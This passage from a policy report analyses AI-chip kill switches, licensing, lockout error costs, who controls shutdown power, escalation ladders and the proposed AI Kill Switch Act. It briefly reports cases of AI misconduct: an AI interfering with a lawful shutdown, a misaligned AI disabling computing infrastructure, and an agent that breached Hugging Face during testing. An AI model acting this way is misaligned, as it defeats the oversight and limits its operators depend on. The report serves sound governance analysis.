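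Failures that lock many chips at once are a bigger danger than individual wrong lockouts. If individual wrong lockouts happened once every ten days on average, they would cost the cluster about $1.2 million a year in stopped time. A single licensing failure that locked all 100,000 chips for 20 hours would cost $4 million. A regulator that measured only how often individual chips lock by mistake could miss this larger risk.

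### How sure a regulator has to be

Let C1 be the harm from acting against an innocent owner's chip, C2 the harm from not acting against an offender's, and p the probability that the chip is in violation. The expected harm from mistakes is (1 − p) × C1 if the regulator acts and p × C2 if it does nothing. The regulator should therefore act when p × C2 is greater than (1 − p) × C1, or equivalently when p is greater than C1/(C1 + C2).

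The table uses illustrative figures, with C2 at $600 per chip.

| Response | Cost to an innocent owner, C1 | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lockout for 30 hours | $60 | 9% |
| Lockout during a ten-day appeal | $480 | 44% |
| Lockout that stops a 100,000-chip job for 10 minutes | $33,000 | 98% |
| Bricking | $30,000 | 98% |

If 1% of chips are diverted, a chip that fails one test has a 48% probability of being diverted. That is high enough to justify a 30-hour lockout and barely high enough for a ten-day one, but far too low for bricking. Two independent failures raise the probability to 98.8%, which is just enough to justify bricking. With the shared outage, the probability is only 88%, which is too low. If only 0.1% of chips are diverted, one failed test doesn't justify even the 30-hour lockout.

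Whether a response is mild also depends on what the chip is doing. Locking a single chip can cost more than the chip is worth if the lock stops a large job. This objection applies mainly to locking one suspicious chip among thousands that have passed, because when evidence implicates a whole cluster, sparing the offender also does more harm.

Chip prices vary over time and between models, but they hardly affect the threshold for bricking. The threshold is 97% at $20,000 per chip and 98.8% at $50,000. Rental prices matter more for a short lockout. If a chip-hour cost $4 instead of $2, the 30-hour lockout would cost $120 and its threshold would be 17%.

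The weakest figure is the $600 for C2. At $2 an hour, that is the value of 300 hours of computing, so it counts only the stolen computing time. If the chip were helping to train a dangerous model, the harm could be far greater. With C2 at $1 million per chip, bricking would be justified at only a 3% probability that the chip was diverted, and a regulator acting at that threshold would destroy about 32 innocent chips for each diverted one. Since a high enough C2 can justify almost any response, officials should publish the figure they use and their reasons for it.

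The rule also compares each response only with doing nothing. Suppose a lockout would prevent $540 of the $600 in harm. Bricking the chip would then prevent only another $60, at an extra cost of $29,940 if the owner is innocent. The regulator would need to be 99.8% sure of a violation to choose bricking over the lockout.

### Cases from software and consumer electronics

Microsoft's Windows Genuine Advantage program checked whether customers' copies of Windows were legitimate. On August 24, 2007, it began rejecting valid ones. Microsoft's *So what happened?* explains that someone had accidentally installed unfinished code on the live servers. Computerworld's *Microsoft blames WGA meltdown on human error* reported that the problem lasted nearly 20 hours. According to Microsoft's *Update on validation issues*, it affected fewer than 12,000 computers. Affected Windows Vista users lost some features,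 including the Aero visual design and part of the built-in protection against spyware, but still received security updates.

The system was fail-open, meaning that every computer passed if the servers were down, but this didn't help because the servers were running and returning wrong results. Microsoft reversed the change within half an hour, but this fixed only part of the problem, and the company lacked the monitoring to notice. A reader suggested in the comments that Microsoft could have disconnected the servers while it repaired them, so that every computer passed. The same emergency measure would work for any chip that fails open, but it would make things worse for a chip that fails closed.

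False accusations also do harm beyond lost computing time. Another commenter, a software developer in Germany, described accusing a son and a daughter's friend of stealing the license key. Both were still angry days later.

In December 2007, Microsoft announced that it would remove the harsher penalty in Vista, called reduced functionality mode, which disabled features until the user activated the system. BetaNews' *Vista SP1 to replace 'Reduced Functionality' with nagware* (2007) quoted a Microsoft executive promising "clear and recurring notices" instead. According to Microsoft's *Taking the next step with Windows Vista SP1*, users without a valid activation would see a message that they could dismiss after 15 seconds, and their desktop background would turn black every hour. The August failure hadn't put any computer into reduced functionality mode, so it wasn't necessarily the reason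 for the change. Microsoft also began to disable the two most common methods of bypassing activation. Combining a milder penalty with stronger measures against evasion is reasonable for chips too.

Apple's "Error 53" was a more severe failure, in which a late 2015 software update disabled some iPhones that someone other than Apple had repaired (Fleishman, 2018, *Australia Fines Apple Millions for Refusing To Repair Bricked iPhones*). The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) found that the repair was usually to a cracked screen. Apple said the error came from a factory test of the fingerprint sensor, and in February 2016 it released software that let owners restore their phones.

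Apple had also told at least 275 Australian customers that they were no longer entitled to a remedy because a third party had repaired their device. ACCC's *iPhone and iPad misrepresentations cost Apple Inc $9 million in penalties* reports that a court ordered Apple to pay A$9 million for misleading customers about their rights, not for disabling the phones. The same problem could arise with AI chips if a tamper check treated an independent repair shop's work as an attack.

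In 2014, FTDI, which makes chips that connect devices to USB ports, set out to disable counterfeits of its products. SparkFun's *FTDI Drivers and Counterfeit Chips* explains that a new driver changed an identification number in the counterfeit chip's permanent memory to zero. The chip then stopped working with any computer, even one without the new driver. The driver reached ordinary users through Windows Update.

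The check may have been accurate, but the penalty fell on device owners instead of the counterfeiter, who had already been paid. Many owners didn't know who had made the chip inside their device, and Techdirt's *IP Is No Excuse* (2014) pointed out that the driver could affect even products whose designers had specified genuine FTDI chips. The Register's *FTDI yanks chip-bricking driver from Windows Update, vows to fight on* (2014) reported that the company withdrew the driver within days and promised "non-invasive" methods.

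FTDI's next attempt was milder but still risky. Hackaday's *FTDI Drivers Break Fake Chips* (2016) found that a later driver left the counterfeit chip's memory alone but replaced the real data with the text "NON GENUINE DEVICE FOUND!" A person at a screen could understand the message, but an industrial or medical machine that expected measurements might malfunction. Anyone who unknowingly buys a stolen accelerator would be in a similar position to the owners of those counterfeit chips. Disabling the buyer's chip is a poor way to punish the smuggler, although it may still be necessary if the buyer could use the chip for something dangerous.

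### Remedies for honest owners

Spare licenses, which allow a chip to keep working when it can't get a new one, are the simplest protection against late messages and server failures. If Windows computers had kept their last valid result for even one day, hardly any customers would have noticed the 2007 outage. However, spare licenses can't correct a faulty sensor, and holders of diverted chips may have them too.

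Retries help with brief faults and add little burden. Suppose a chip counts as failing only if it fails the 1% test three times in a row. If the errors are independent, false alarms fall from 9,900 to about one, but true alarms also fall, from 9,000 to 7,290, because a diverted chip has three chances to pass. The tries should be hours apart, since a 72-minute slowdown could make all three fail if they were within the same hour.

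A staged rollout limits the damage from a faulty update or a badly chosen rule. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update without trying it on a small group first, and it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. A regulator with 1,000,000 chips could apply a new test to 10,000 of them and expect about 189 flags. If it got 5,000, it could stop the rollout and look for the error. The 10,000 chips should come from a few small sites. A random sample would reach almost every large cluster, and one wrong lockout in a cluster could halt all of its jobs.

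Advance notice works well for expiring credentials because the expiry date is known. In October 2026, Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* warned companies about certificates that would expire the following May and June, since some Windows versions would need manual changes. A licensing authority could give similar notice of any change that requires owners to update their chips.

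An appeal is the only one of these remedies that lets an owner present evidence, such as a receipt for a resold chip or a repair record. It is useful only if it is quick. At $2 an hour, each day of waiting costs the owner $48 per chip. Slow appeals therefore make mistaken lockouts more expensive, so the regulator must be more confident that a violation occurred to justify one.

Staffing could be a serious obstacle. An official who reviews ten cases a day would need 1,890 working days, or more than seven years, to get through the 18,900 alarms from one test. Weekly tests would require almost 400 reviewers. A second automatic test would cut the caseload by more than half before human review. IAPS considers the US export-control office short of money and modern technology even for its current work, so a large appeals system would need its own funding.

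Restoring the chip while the appeal continues would protect honest owners best, but an offender could appeal just to keep working. The regulator could limit this by granting one short extension per chip. It could also lend the owner a replacement. IAPS suggests that the export-control office could keep a stock of chips to replace those sent in for random inspections, and the same stock could replace wrongly locked chips. A 100,000-chip cluster with one wrong lockout every ten days would need only one loan chip at a time on average if each case took ten days to resolve.

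Compensation covers losses that the other remedies don't prevent. The regulator would owe owners about $594,000 for locking all 9,900 wrongly flagged chips for 30 hours, at $60 each, or $297 million for bricking them. Having to pay these amounts from its own budget would give it a strong reason to improve its tests and choose reversible responses. Payments based only on the idle chip would still be far too low for the owner of a large cluster, who loses $33,000 because all the other chips have to wait. The scheme should therefore cover the interrupted job, with cluster records as proof and a cap so that owners have a reason to keep standby chips and recover quickly.

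## Who can trigger a response, and how that power can be misused

An honest owner's chip can stop because of a faulty test or because someone who controls the mechanism chooses to stop it. A government could withhold licenses from a trade rival's data centers, or a chipmaker could lock a customer's chips to win a contract dispute. The risk depends on who can trigger the response, and existing designs give that power to very different people.

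### Who holds the power

A tamper-responding enclosure follows a rule that its designers fixed years earlier. Nobody can command it to destroy a rival's chip or exempt a friend's, but an owner with a good excuse also cannot appeal to anyone.

A region lock also follows a fixed rule, but whoever runs the landmark servers could lock every chip in a city by switching off the only server close enough to confirm their location. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that the server's owner could target places but not individual devices. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes requiring new AI chips to attest to their location to function. If the attestation identified the chip, whoever checked it could also refuse one company's chips while accepting those of the company next door.

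A chipmaker has some power over every chip that runs its signed firmware, because it can sign an update that changes what the chip does. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a design in which the regulator issues licenses and the firmware stores the regulator's public key, but the maker could release firmware that trusts a different key. Petrie argues that the maker should probably not decide who gets a license, partly because it would want to avoid the bad publicity of refusing a customer. Sastry and colleagues write that makers could use the same kind of mechanism to enforce their own terms of service.

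A regulator that issues chip-specific licenses has the widest discretion, since it can cut off one owner without affecting others. Governments could also share the power. Petrie and colleagues describe possible rule-setters for their device, from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states (a minimum number that must agree).

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, set out the company's objections to proposals for built-in controls that could disable GPUs remotely.

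One concern is that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Security engineers normally layer protections so that no one flaw can shut down a system, but a kill switch is a single control designed to shut it down. If the switch is part of the hardware, the owner can't remove it.

Reber also assumes that outsiders will find the control and use it. He calls kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and lists systems that already use Nvidia's chips, including MRI scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. Governments and companies rushed to fix the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in ordinary processors after researchers found them. Reber sees a deliberate kill switch as the same kind of flaw, one that companies are legally expected to fix, not create.

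Reber also expects customers to lose trust in American technology. Reber compares such a chip to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, in case the dealer decides the buyer shouldn't be driving.

Reber's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted phone calls, but the government kept a copy of each chip's key, an arrangement called key escrow. According to Reber, researchers found fundamental flaws in the system, and the government's access was enough to undermine users' confidence.

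The comparison with the Clipper chip is strongest on trust, because the government split each Clipper key between two agencies and still did not win over the public. It is weaker on security, because a Clipper key let its holder read private conversations, while a licensing key gives no access to data. The best-known Clipper flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. A similar flaw in a licensing scheme would let owners run chips without permission, which would weaken enforcement but would not help a hacker stop anyone else's chips.

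Reber mainly attacks controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent. A published licensing scheme is not secret, but the buyer's consent would mean little if every leading chip had the same function. Nvidia has also started to use "consent" more loosely. Reber praised monitoring software that customers run with their "knowledge and consent", but Nvidia now requires overseas neoclouds to install its monitoring tool, though the tool only reports.

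### How designers can reply

A chip with a dead man's switch has no "off" command for a hacker to send. Petrie chose this design with smugglers in mind, but it also protects honest owners. Someone who stole the licensing key could only give chips permission to run. To stop them, an attacker would have to cut off new licenses until existing ones expired, or exploit a flaw in the mechanism itself. This answers Reber's point about hackers well, but it doesn't cover designs that accept throttling or shutdown commands from outside, such as Forzani's.

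Regulators can also require several signatures on each license, so that one stolen key or one corrupt official isn't enough to issue one. Giving each batch of chips its own key would also limit how many chips a thief could unlock. If a million chips came in 20 batches, one stolen key could unlock 50,000 of them. That is still five times the scale of 10,000 chips that Petrie's design aims to prevent, so a maker would need at least 100 batches. The keys would also have to be stored in separate places, or one break-in could expose them all.

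The remaining reply is to let outsiders inspect the design. Petrie and Aarne propose open-source hardware, and their companion report on international security explains that existing commercial designs may not be good enough because chip companies hurry to release products and buyers are poorly placed to judge security. If rival governments designed the mechanism together and had to justify each choice, one of them would find it harder to slip in a weakness. The NSA has long been suspected of doing this to two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie think a hidden weakness could be even harder to spot in a physical enclosure than in cryptography.

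Inspectors also have to check that the finished chips match the published design. Aarne and Petrie suggest extensive tests on about one device in 1,000. If someone had compromised 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one, but with 100 compromised devices the chance would be only about 10%. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, identifies hardware auditability as the biggest problem with using secure areas inside chips to monitor AI.

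For rivals who can't agree on one design, Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs each supply a security processor, with the device locking if the processors give different answers. Neither bloc could then secretly loosen the rules, but either could still stop the device by making its own processor give a wrong answer. The arrangement therefore protects against hidden permissions much better than against a hidden kill switch.

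### Withholding a license is also an off switch

None of these replies removes the power to stop a chip. A regulator can stop a chip by declining to renew its license as surely as by sending a command, only later. In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* called CNAS's operating license "the proposed ultimate kill switch". In Reber's comparison, the dealer would have to press a button every week to keep the parking brake off.

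A dead man's switch therefore moves the power from anyone who can reach the chip to whoever issues the licenses. This is an improvement because there are far fewer license issuers than hackers, and the law can hold issuers to account. But it may also make abuse easier to disguise, because a refused renewal can look like a backlog, whereas a shutdown command leaves a record of someone's decision. A law could reduce this problem by requiring the regulator to renew every license by a deadline unless it publishes a reason for refusing.

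### Stolen and lost signing keys

A thief who steals the licensing key can issue licenses for every chip that accepts it, whereas if the key is lost, no one can issue licenses with it. Chips built to Petrie's 2025 design can't switch to a new key, so theft would unlock them permanently. Under the 2024 firmware design, the maker could replace the key with an update, but smugglers wouldn't install it.

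The maker's firmware key is an even better target. Petrie's 2024 paper warns that someone who stole it, or persuaded an employee to misuse it, could make altered firmware look genuine. The altered firmware could omit the license check or, if owners installed it, shut down their chips. This is closer to the attack Reber fears, but any chip with signed firmware already has this weakness, whether or not it needs a license.

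If every copy of the licensing key were lost, chips with 14-day licenses and no spare licenses would all stop within two weeks. They would stop permanently if their wiring accepted no other key. An enemy that wanted to cripple a country's AI industry might therefore try to destroy every copy of the key instead of stealing one.

Besides encrypted backups, Petrie recommends strict physical access controls and certified hardware security modules to store and use the keys. Backups make loss less likely, but each one is another copy to steal. Requiring several independent keys avoids much of this trade-off. The table assumes that five authorities each hold one key, and that each key has a 1% chance per year of theft and a separate 1% chance of loss.

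| Signatures a license needs | Who can stop a chip by refusing | Yearly chance that thieves can issue licenses | Yearly chance that lost keys stop every chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | All five together | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Any three | Any three | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| All five | Any one | 1 in 10 billion | 4.9% |

With a single key, both chances would be 1%, so a three-of-five rule cuts each by a factor of about 1,000. The reduction would be smaller if the authorities bought the same model of security module and it had a flaw.

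### When governments share control

The number of governments that must sign a license determines who can abuse the system. If every government in a group had to sign, any one of them could stop the others' chips by refusing. Aarne and Petrie describe an arrangement in which a signature from any one major state is enough, so a chip would be disabled only if all of them refused to sign. That protects countries from each other, but it wouldn't restrain a government that signed licenses for its own dangerous projects. It would mainly work against criminals and companies that no participating government was willing to support.

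Requiring several states to approve the rules creates a similar problem. In the basic scheme that Aarne and Petrie propose, a few major states would all have to sign each set of rules, which might expire after three months. If they didn't agree on a new set before the old one expired, every chip would lock. A state that had secretly learned to defeat the mechanism could refuse to sign and shut down everyone's chips except its own.

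To prevent this, a majority could have the power to extend the old rules. But with three signatories, two could still coerce the third. If one signature were enough for an extension, a state could publicly approve stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centers. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each state's signing device could number its signatures to prevent such double signing, but leave the details to future research. Another option is a ratchet, under which rules could only become more permissive. This would stop anyone from using a later update to cripple a rival, but it would also prevent tightening the rules in response to a new danger.

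Sastry and colleagues also point out that giving many parties a veto can block desirable projects as well as dangerous ones, and that the parties would need to know enough about a training run to judge it, which could expose commercial secrets. Ansari lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory among the open questions. Nobody has designed a shared-control system in detail.

### The H20 dispute

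In 2025, China asked whether the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under US export limits, could be controlled remotely. The US government had banned its sale in April and then lifted the ban. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was meant to keep China "addicted" to American technology, according to Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip*.

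On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20 and to supply documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates the regulator's statement, which gave two main grounds: American lawmakers had called for tracking features on exported chips, and American AI experts had reportedly said that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature. Neither is evidence that anyone had put a shutdown function into the H20. About eight months later, Ansari still rated remote disablement as needing research and development.

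*Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reported that Nvidia denied its chips had backdoors, and Reber's statement followed within a week. The denial is plausible, but outsiders can't easily confirm it because Nvidia's designs are secret. Open designs would have helped the company here.

The regulator does not appear to have published any finding about the H20. The dispute has become part of a wider one over whether China should buy American chips at all. In September 2025, the same regulator reportedly told large technology companies to cancel orders for a newer Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Engadget's *China reportedly bans tech companies from buying NVIDIA's AI chips* noted that this was stronger than the regulator's earlier guidance against the H20. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards* describes Beijing's motives as unclear, and reducing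 dependence on a rival is as likely a reason as fear of backdoors.

In January 2026, the United States agreed to consider exports of the more powerful H200 to China. Chinese customs officials then received orders to block the chip, according to heise online's *USA allow export, but China does not let second-rate AI chips in*, but reports that month also said China would admit several hundred thousand. The US later cleared ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that Nvidia had not yet delivered any. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, Beijing will have a stronger argument about tracking, though the bill's March text does not let officials use it to require a kill switch.

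Countries that import chips have reason for concern even if no chip contains a backdoor. Ansari argues that remote disablement would give a few chip-producing states, mainly the United States, leverage that importing countries will resist, and that better engineering can't solve this political problem. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as one signatory, but a small country would still have only a fraction of a vote over its own data centers. Sastry and colleagues warn that denying countries access to chips encourages them to build a separate supply chain. Fear of a remote shutdown would probably have the same effect, and chips from that supply chain might have no governance functions.

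### Whether the power is worth creating

In a 2024 paper, Sastry and colleagues conclude that remote enforcement "may only be warranted if the expected harm from AI is extremely high." They give no figure for that threshold. Their concerns include privacy, abuse by officials, and sabotage by criminals or by a misaligned AI system that learned to disable computing infrastructure. They would limit remote enforcement to cases where acting quickly is especially valuable, and exclude consumer hardware and small-scale computing.

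Lennart Heim, a coauthor of that paper, gives similar warnings in an article with Anderljung and Belfield, which Ansari cites. They caution that intrusive controls on computing power could infringe civil liberties and that centralized control could entrench existing inequalities of power. They also note that chips with built-in networking limits don't yet exist.

In an independent critique that April, the security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) doubted that larger models are necessarily more dangerous and compared hardware governance to digital rights management, the technology that stops people from copying films and games they have bought. The mechanism would have to be nearly perfect because the adversary has the chip and can refuse to install fixes. If attackers could exploit one software flaw on every chip, they could easily bypass them all. Rohlf also expects hostile governments to target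 the source code and the computers of the engineers who write it.

Rohlf adds that the mechanism offers no protection unless every sufficiently powerful GPU has it, since an offender will choose one that doesn't. If offenders can easily avoid the mechanism, it could lose most of its value against smugglers while still giving a government or a thief the same power over owners who follow the rules.

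## Escalation from mild to severe responses

A regulator that can only ignore a failed check or lock the chip will sometimes overreact and sometimes wait too long. An escalation ladder gives it options in between. It is an ordered set of responses, with rules for moving a case from milder ones to harsher ones and back. A complete ladder has four parts:

- the steps themselves, such as an alert, a slowdown and a lockout
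- the events that move a case up, such as new evidence or a missed deadline
- the person or device that confirms each move
- the way back down, including how long an old failure counts against the owner

The process for reversing an escalation matters most to innocent owners, because false alarms will subject some of them to harsher responses even if the first ones are mild.

### The enforcement pyramid

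The idea of escalating responses comes from Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), a book about how agencies get companies to obey the law. It describes a pyramid with persuasion at the wide base, then a warning letter, a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's license and, at the tip, permanent loss of the license. The regulator starts at the base, moves up if the company keeps breaking the rules, and moves back down if it cooperates. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls this arguably the most influential recent model of how regulators enforce rules.

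Mild steps work partly because harsher ones can follow. *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (Braithwaite, 2007) explains that most taxpayers will comply after persuasion and education if they see the authority as legitimate and know that it can use coercion. Braithwaite's web page *Responsive Regulation* lists several studies as evidence that the approach works, including a 2016 review of research on deterring corporate crime. However, Braithwaite isn't a neutral judge of the model. Companies that stay in business under a regulator's supervision are also easier to persuade than smugglers.

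The main difficulty in applying the pyramid to chips is that the mild steps put pressure on the registered owner, while the harsh ones affect whoever has the chip.

A chip with an expiring license moves to a more severe response automatically unless an official renews the license. In ordinary regulation, a case stays at the same stage until an official acts, so a backlog gives the company more time. Automatic escalation keeps smugglers from benefiting from such delays, but an understaffed agency would also accidentally punish honest owners by failing to renew their licenses in time.

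*Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) mentions an alternative to the pyramid, in which the regulator responds to an organization's reasons for breaking the rule. For example, a university whose firewall blocks location checks needs a technician, and a harsher threat won't help it find the fault. The ladder of responses for chips should therefore include asking the owner for an explanation early on.

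### What the chip proposals offer

None of the main proposals for governed chips includes a full sequence of responses from mild to severe. The CNAS plan introduces the mechanism in stages, starting with firmware and strengthening the hardware later, but it doesn't cover what happens to one chip after repeated failures. O'Gara and colleagues let an unlicensed chip either shut down or run at reduced capacity, but the chip doesn't move from one to the other. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* mentions automatic shutdown, severe slowdowns, licensing and limits on connections without putting them in order.

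Petrie and colleagues describe a wider range of options for their sealed device. It could be limited to verifying claims, it could enforce rules that are generally the same for everyone, or it could require licenses, which let an authority act against one owner. A license might cover only high-risk actions, such as very large training runs, or it might cover any use of the chip.

Petrie and colleagues suggest binding commitments as an option between verification and outside rules. An owner could commit its devices to a set of rules for a fixed period, with no way to cancel, and the devices could prove this to others. Two rival governments might each make the same commitment and renew it well before it expired. If one failed to renew, the other would have some warning before the old commitment ended.

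These options describe how much power to build into a device, and moving between them would usually take a new agreement, though one feature could be used to escalate. The device might have to install a firmware update about every three months or else block the chip. The authorities could shorten this interval to a week for an owner under suspicion. But an owner who disconnected the device before receiving the change would keep the old interval, and could run the chip for up to three months.

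Ma and Forzani make the most direct case for intermediate steps. They want "a continuous response proportional to the uncertainty of the threat", and argue that a full shutdown suits only a threat that is certain and severe. Their proposal makes sense if the response gets stronger as a violation becomes more likely. Read literally, it would mean no response to a chip that someone has caught breaking the rules, because that violation is certain.

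Even that doesn't always follow. Let p be the probability of a violation and x the share of its speed that the chip loses, from 0 to 1. Let C1 be the cost of a full stop to an innocent owner, and C2 the harm that a full stop would prevent. If the cost and the prevented harm both grow in proportion to x, the expected benefit of the response is

x × (p × C2 − (1 − p) × C1).

The part in brackets doesn't depend on x, so a partial slowdown is never the best choice. The regulator should stop the chip completely if that part is positive and leave the chip alone if it is negative.

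The result changes if the first cuts in speed cost an innocent owner little, for example because the owner can drop the least valuable work first. If the owner's cost grows with the square of x, the best x is p × C2 / (2 × (1 − p) × C1), up to a maximum of 1. When C1 and C2 are equal, the chip should cut its speed by a quarter at a 33% chance of a violation, cut it by half at 50%, and stop completely at 67%.

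The argument for gradual throttling is good for a chip that works alone but weak for one in a large training job, where a slow chip can delay all the others. It is also weak when the offender has many spare chips, because a mild slowdown might prevent no harm. The better reason for mild steps is that they give the regulator time to collect evidence.

### Nvidia's timed steps for virtual GPUs

Nvidia already sells software that reduces performance in steps. A data center can divide one GPU among several virtual machines, which are software versions of separate computers. Each needs a license, which it borrows from a server when it starts and returns when it shuts down. Nvidia's *Licensing* page, part of its current documentation, describes the steps for computing work, and its *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* for release 16 describes the steps for graphics.

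| Situation | Time at full capability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics work, no license | 20 minutes | 15 frames per second and slower computing; after 24 hours, 3 frames per second and no computing |
| AI and other computing, no license | 20 minutes | Computing speed falls to an idle level |
| AI and other computing, lost contact with the license server | 7 days by default | Performance degrades until the machine gets its license back |

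A computing machine returns to full capability as soon as it gets a valid license, and NVIDIA's *About GRID Licensing Reference* explains that a license also removes the graphics restrictions. Nobody has to review the case first.

A machine that had a license and lost contact gets seven days, while one that never had a license gets 20 minutes, because a broken connection is a likely explanation for the first and a poor one for the second. This distinction is the most useful idea for governed chips. A chip with a long record of passed checks could similarly get more time than one that has never passed. This would help honest owners, but it could also give more time to a diverted chip, which may have passed every check before it was diverted.

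Nvidia's steps depend only on time, and no person confirms them. That is reasonable when the penalty is slow software and the remedy is to buy a license. The people trying to defeat Nvidia's mechanism are also much less capable than those a governed chip would face. For some graphics deployments, Nvidia relies on the license agreement, with no technical enforcement. The graphics countdown begins when the machine starts up, so a restart resets it. A governed chip would have to store its current step in memory that survives a restart.

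### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give US officials a range of powers over AI systems, though not over chips. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23. It would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offered them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

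Companies would have to be able to stop a system from running, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts, and shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", in which companies would match their response to how severe and immediate the risk was. Responses would include throttling the system or its computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it, shutting it down, and moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. Backups would be useful for chips as well. A hospital could keep an older, unrestricted machine ready in case its licensed ones stopped.

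The secretary of homeland security would have a separate emergency power to order a "proportionate" response after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determining that a serious incident had occurred. Such incidents include an AI system interfering with a lawful shutdown, or unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes this as a power to order a slowdown or shutdown. The clause on emergency orders doesn't name throttling but probably allows it, because its list of possible actions isn't exhaustive.

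Under the bill, a company would use the graduated measures when there was a credible risk of an incident, while officials could issue an order only after an incident had occurred. This would protect companies from orders based on suspicion, but officials couldn't use the emergency power to prevent the first incident.

The bill is weakest on how an order ends, because it sets no end date and no condition for lifting the order. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the department would have five days to decide. If the department didn't answer, the request would count as refused. The order would stay in force during this process. If it idled 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a week's wait would cost $33.6 million. Fines for defying the order could reach $20 million a day, about four times the cost of obeying it, so most companies would obey and appeal. A company could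 also ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January, after which it would have to be reintroduced. The article also notes that the bill might not cover incidents like the one OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced it, in which an agent built on OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That breach began during an internal test of an unreleased model, and the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others.

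Under the bill, after a company confirmed that it had obeyed an order, the department would have to verify this through audits, system data, or inspections. Attestation could supply some of that evidence, because a governed chip could sign a report that it had stopped running the model.

### A ladder for governed chips

The table combines responses from the proposals and from existing products into one escalation ladder, which no company or government has adopted.

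| Trigger | Evidence of a violation | First response | What leads to a harsher one | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overheating or a power fault | Almost none | Shut down, keep all keys | Nothing | Restart after repair |
| Missed or late location check | Weak | Report and retry at full speed | Seven days without a pass or an explanation; the regulator stops renewing the license | Pass a check, or prove where the chip is |
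| Work that looks like forbidden training | Weak | Ask the owner | A different kind of evidence; an official confirms | Show job records |
| Unlisted chip in a pod | Moderate, since it may be a repair | Limit the pod's outside links | The maker finds no record of a replacement; an official confirms | The maker signs a new list |
| Expired license | Strong that permission is missing, weak that anyone cheated | Slow to 1% of full speed | Seven days at 1%; the chip locks itself | Load a new license |
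| Altered firmware | Strong that something changed, weak about who did it | Refuse to start | Failure returns after reinstallation; the maker inspects | Reinstall signed firmware |
| Fast replies that place the chip in a forbidden area | Strong | Lock, with a quick review by an official | The review confirms diversion; investigators take over | Correct the record or return the chip |
| Several sensors detect that someone is cutting into the case | Strong | Erase keys at once | The chip blows its fuses, if the design includes them | The maker inspects the chip and installs new keys |

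The passage of time alone can escalate the response no further than a lockout, which a valid license can reverse. The chip erases keys or blows fuses only if it detects signs of a physical attack. It can slow down or lock itself without receiving a message, so both responses also work when it is disconnected.

The seven-day limit for missed checks depends on how quickly owners fix honest faults. Suppose a regulator checks a million chips daily. Each day, 1,000 honest chips miss the check (one in 1,000, as in the 5G location scheme), and smugglers divert ten chips, or about 0.4% of all the chips in a year. Owners fix most faults quickly, so assume that one honest failure in 100 lasts three days and one in 1,000 lasts seven.

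| Time since the missed check | Honest chips still silent | Diverted chips still silent | Chance that a silent chip is diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 3 days | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 7 days | 1 | 10 | 91% |

The chance of a violation rises from 1% to 91% without an inspection or a second test, because honest owners repair faults. After three days, it is high enough to justify a query and even a short lockout under the threshold rule for weighing mistakes. After seven days, refusing renewal is easy to defend. These figures are illustrative, and remote sites with poor repair services would need longer. A regulator could measure actual repair times during a trial period in which chips only reported.

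### One chip, two owners

Suppose each chip has a 14-day license that comes up for renewal after seven days. The regulator renews it only if the chip has passed a location check since the last renewal or the owner has shown where the chip is. If the license runs out, the chip drops to 1% speed for seven days and then locks. The license doesn't run down while the chip is switched off.

On day 0 the chip renews its license in the morning but misses its location check in the evening. The cause could be a firewall change at a university, or someone could be smuggling the chip.

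| Day | Rule | The university's chip | The smuggler's chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Missed check; the regulator's system records it | Runs at full speed | Switched off, in transit |
| 1–2 | Chip keeps retrying | Runs at full speed | Silent |
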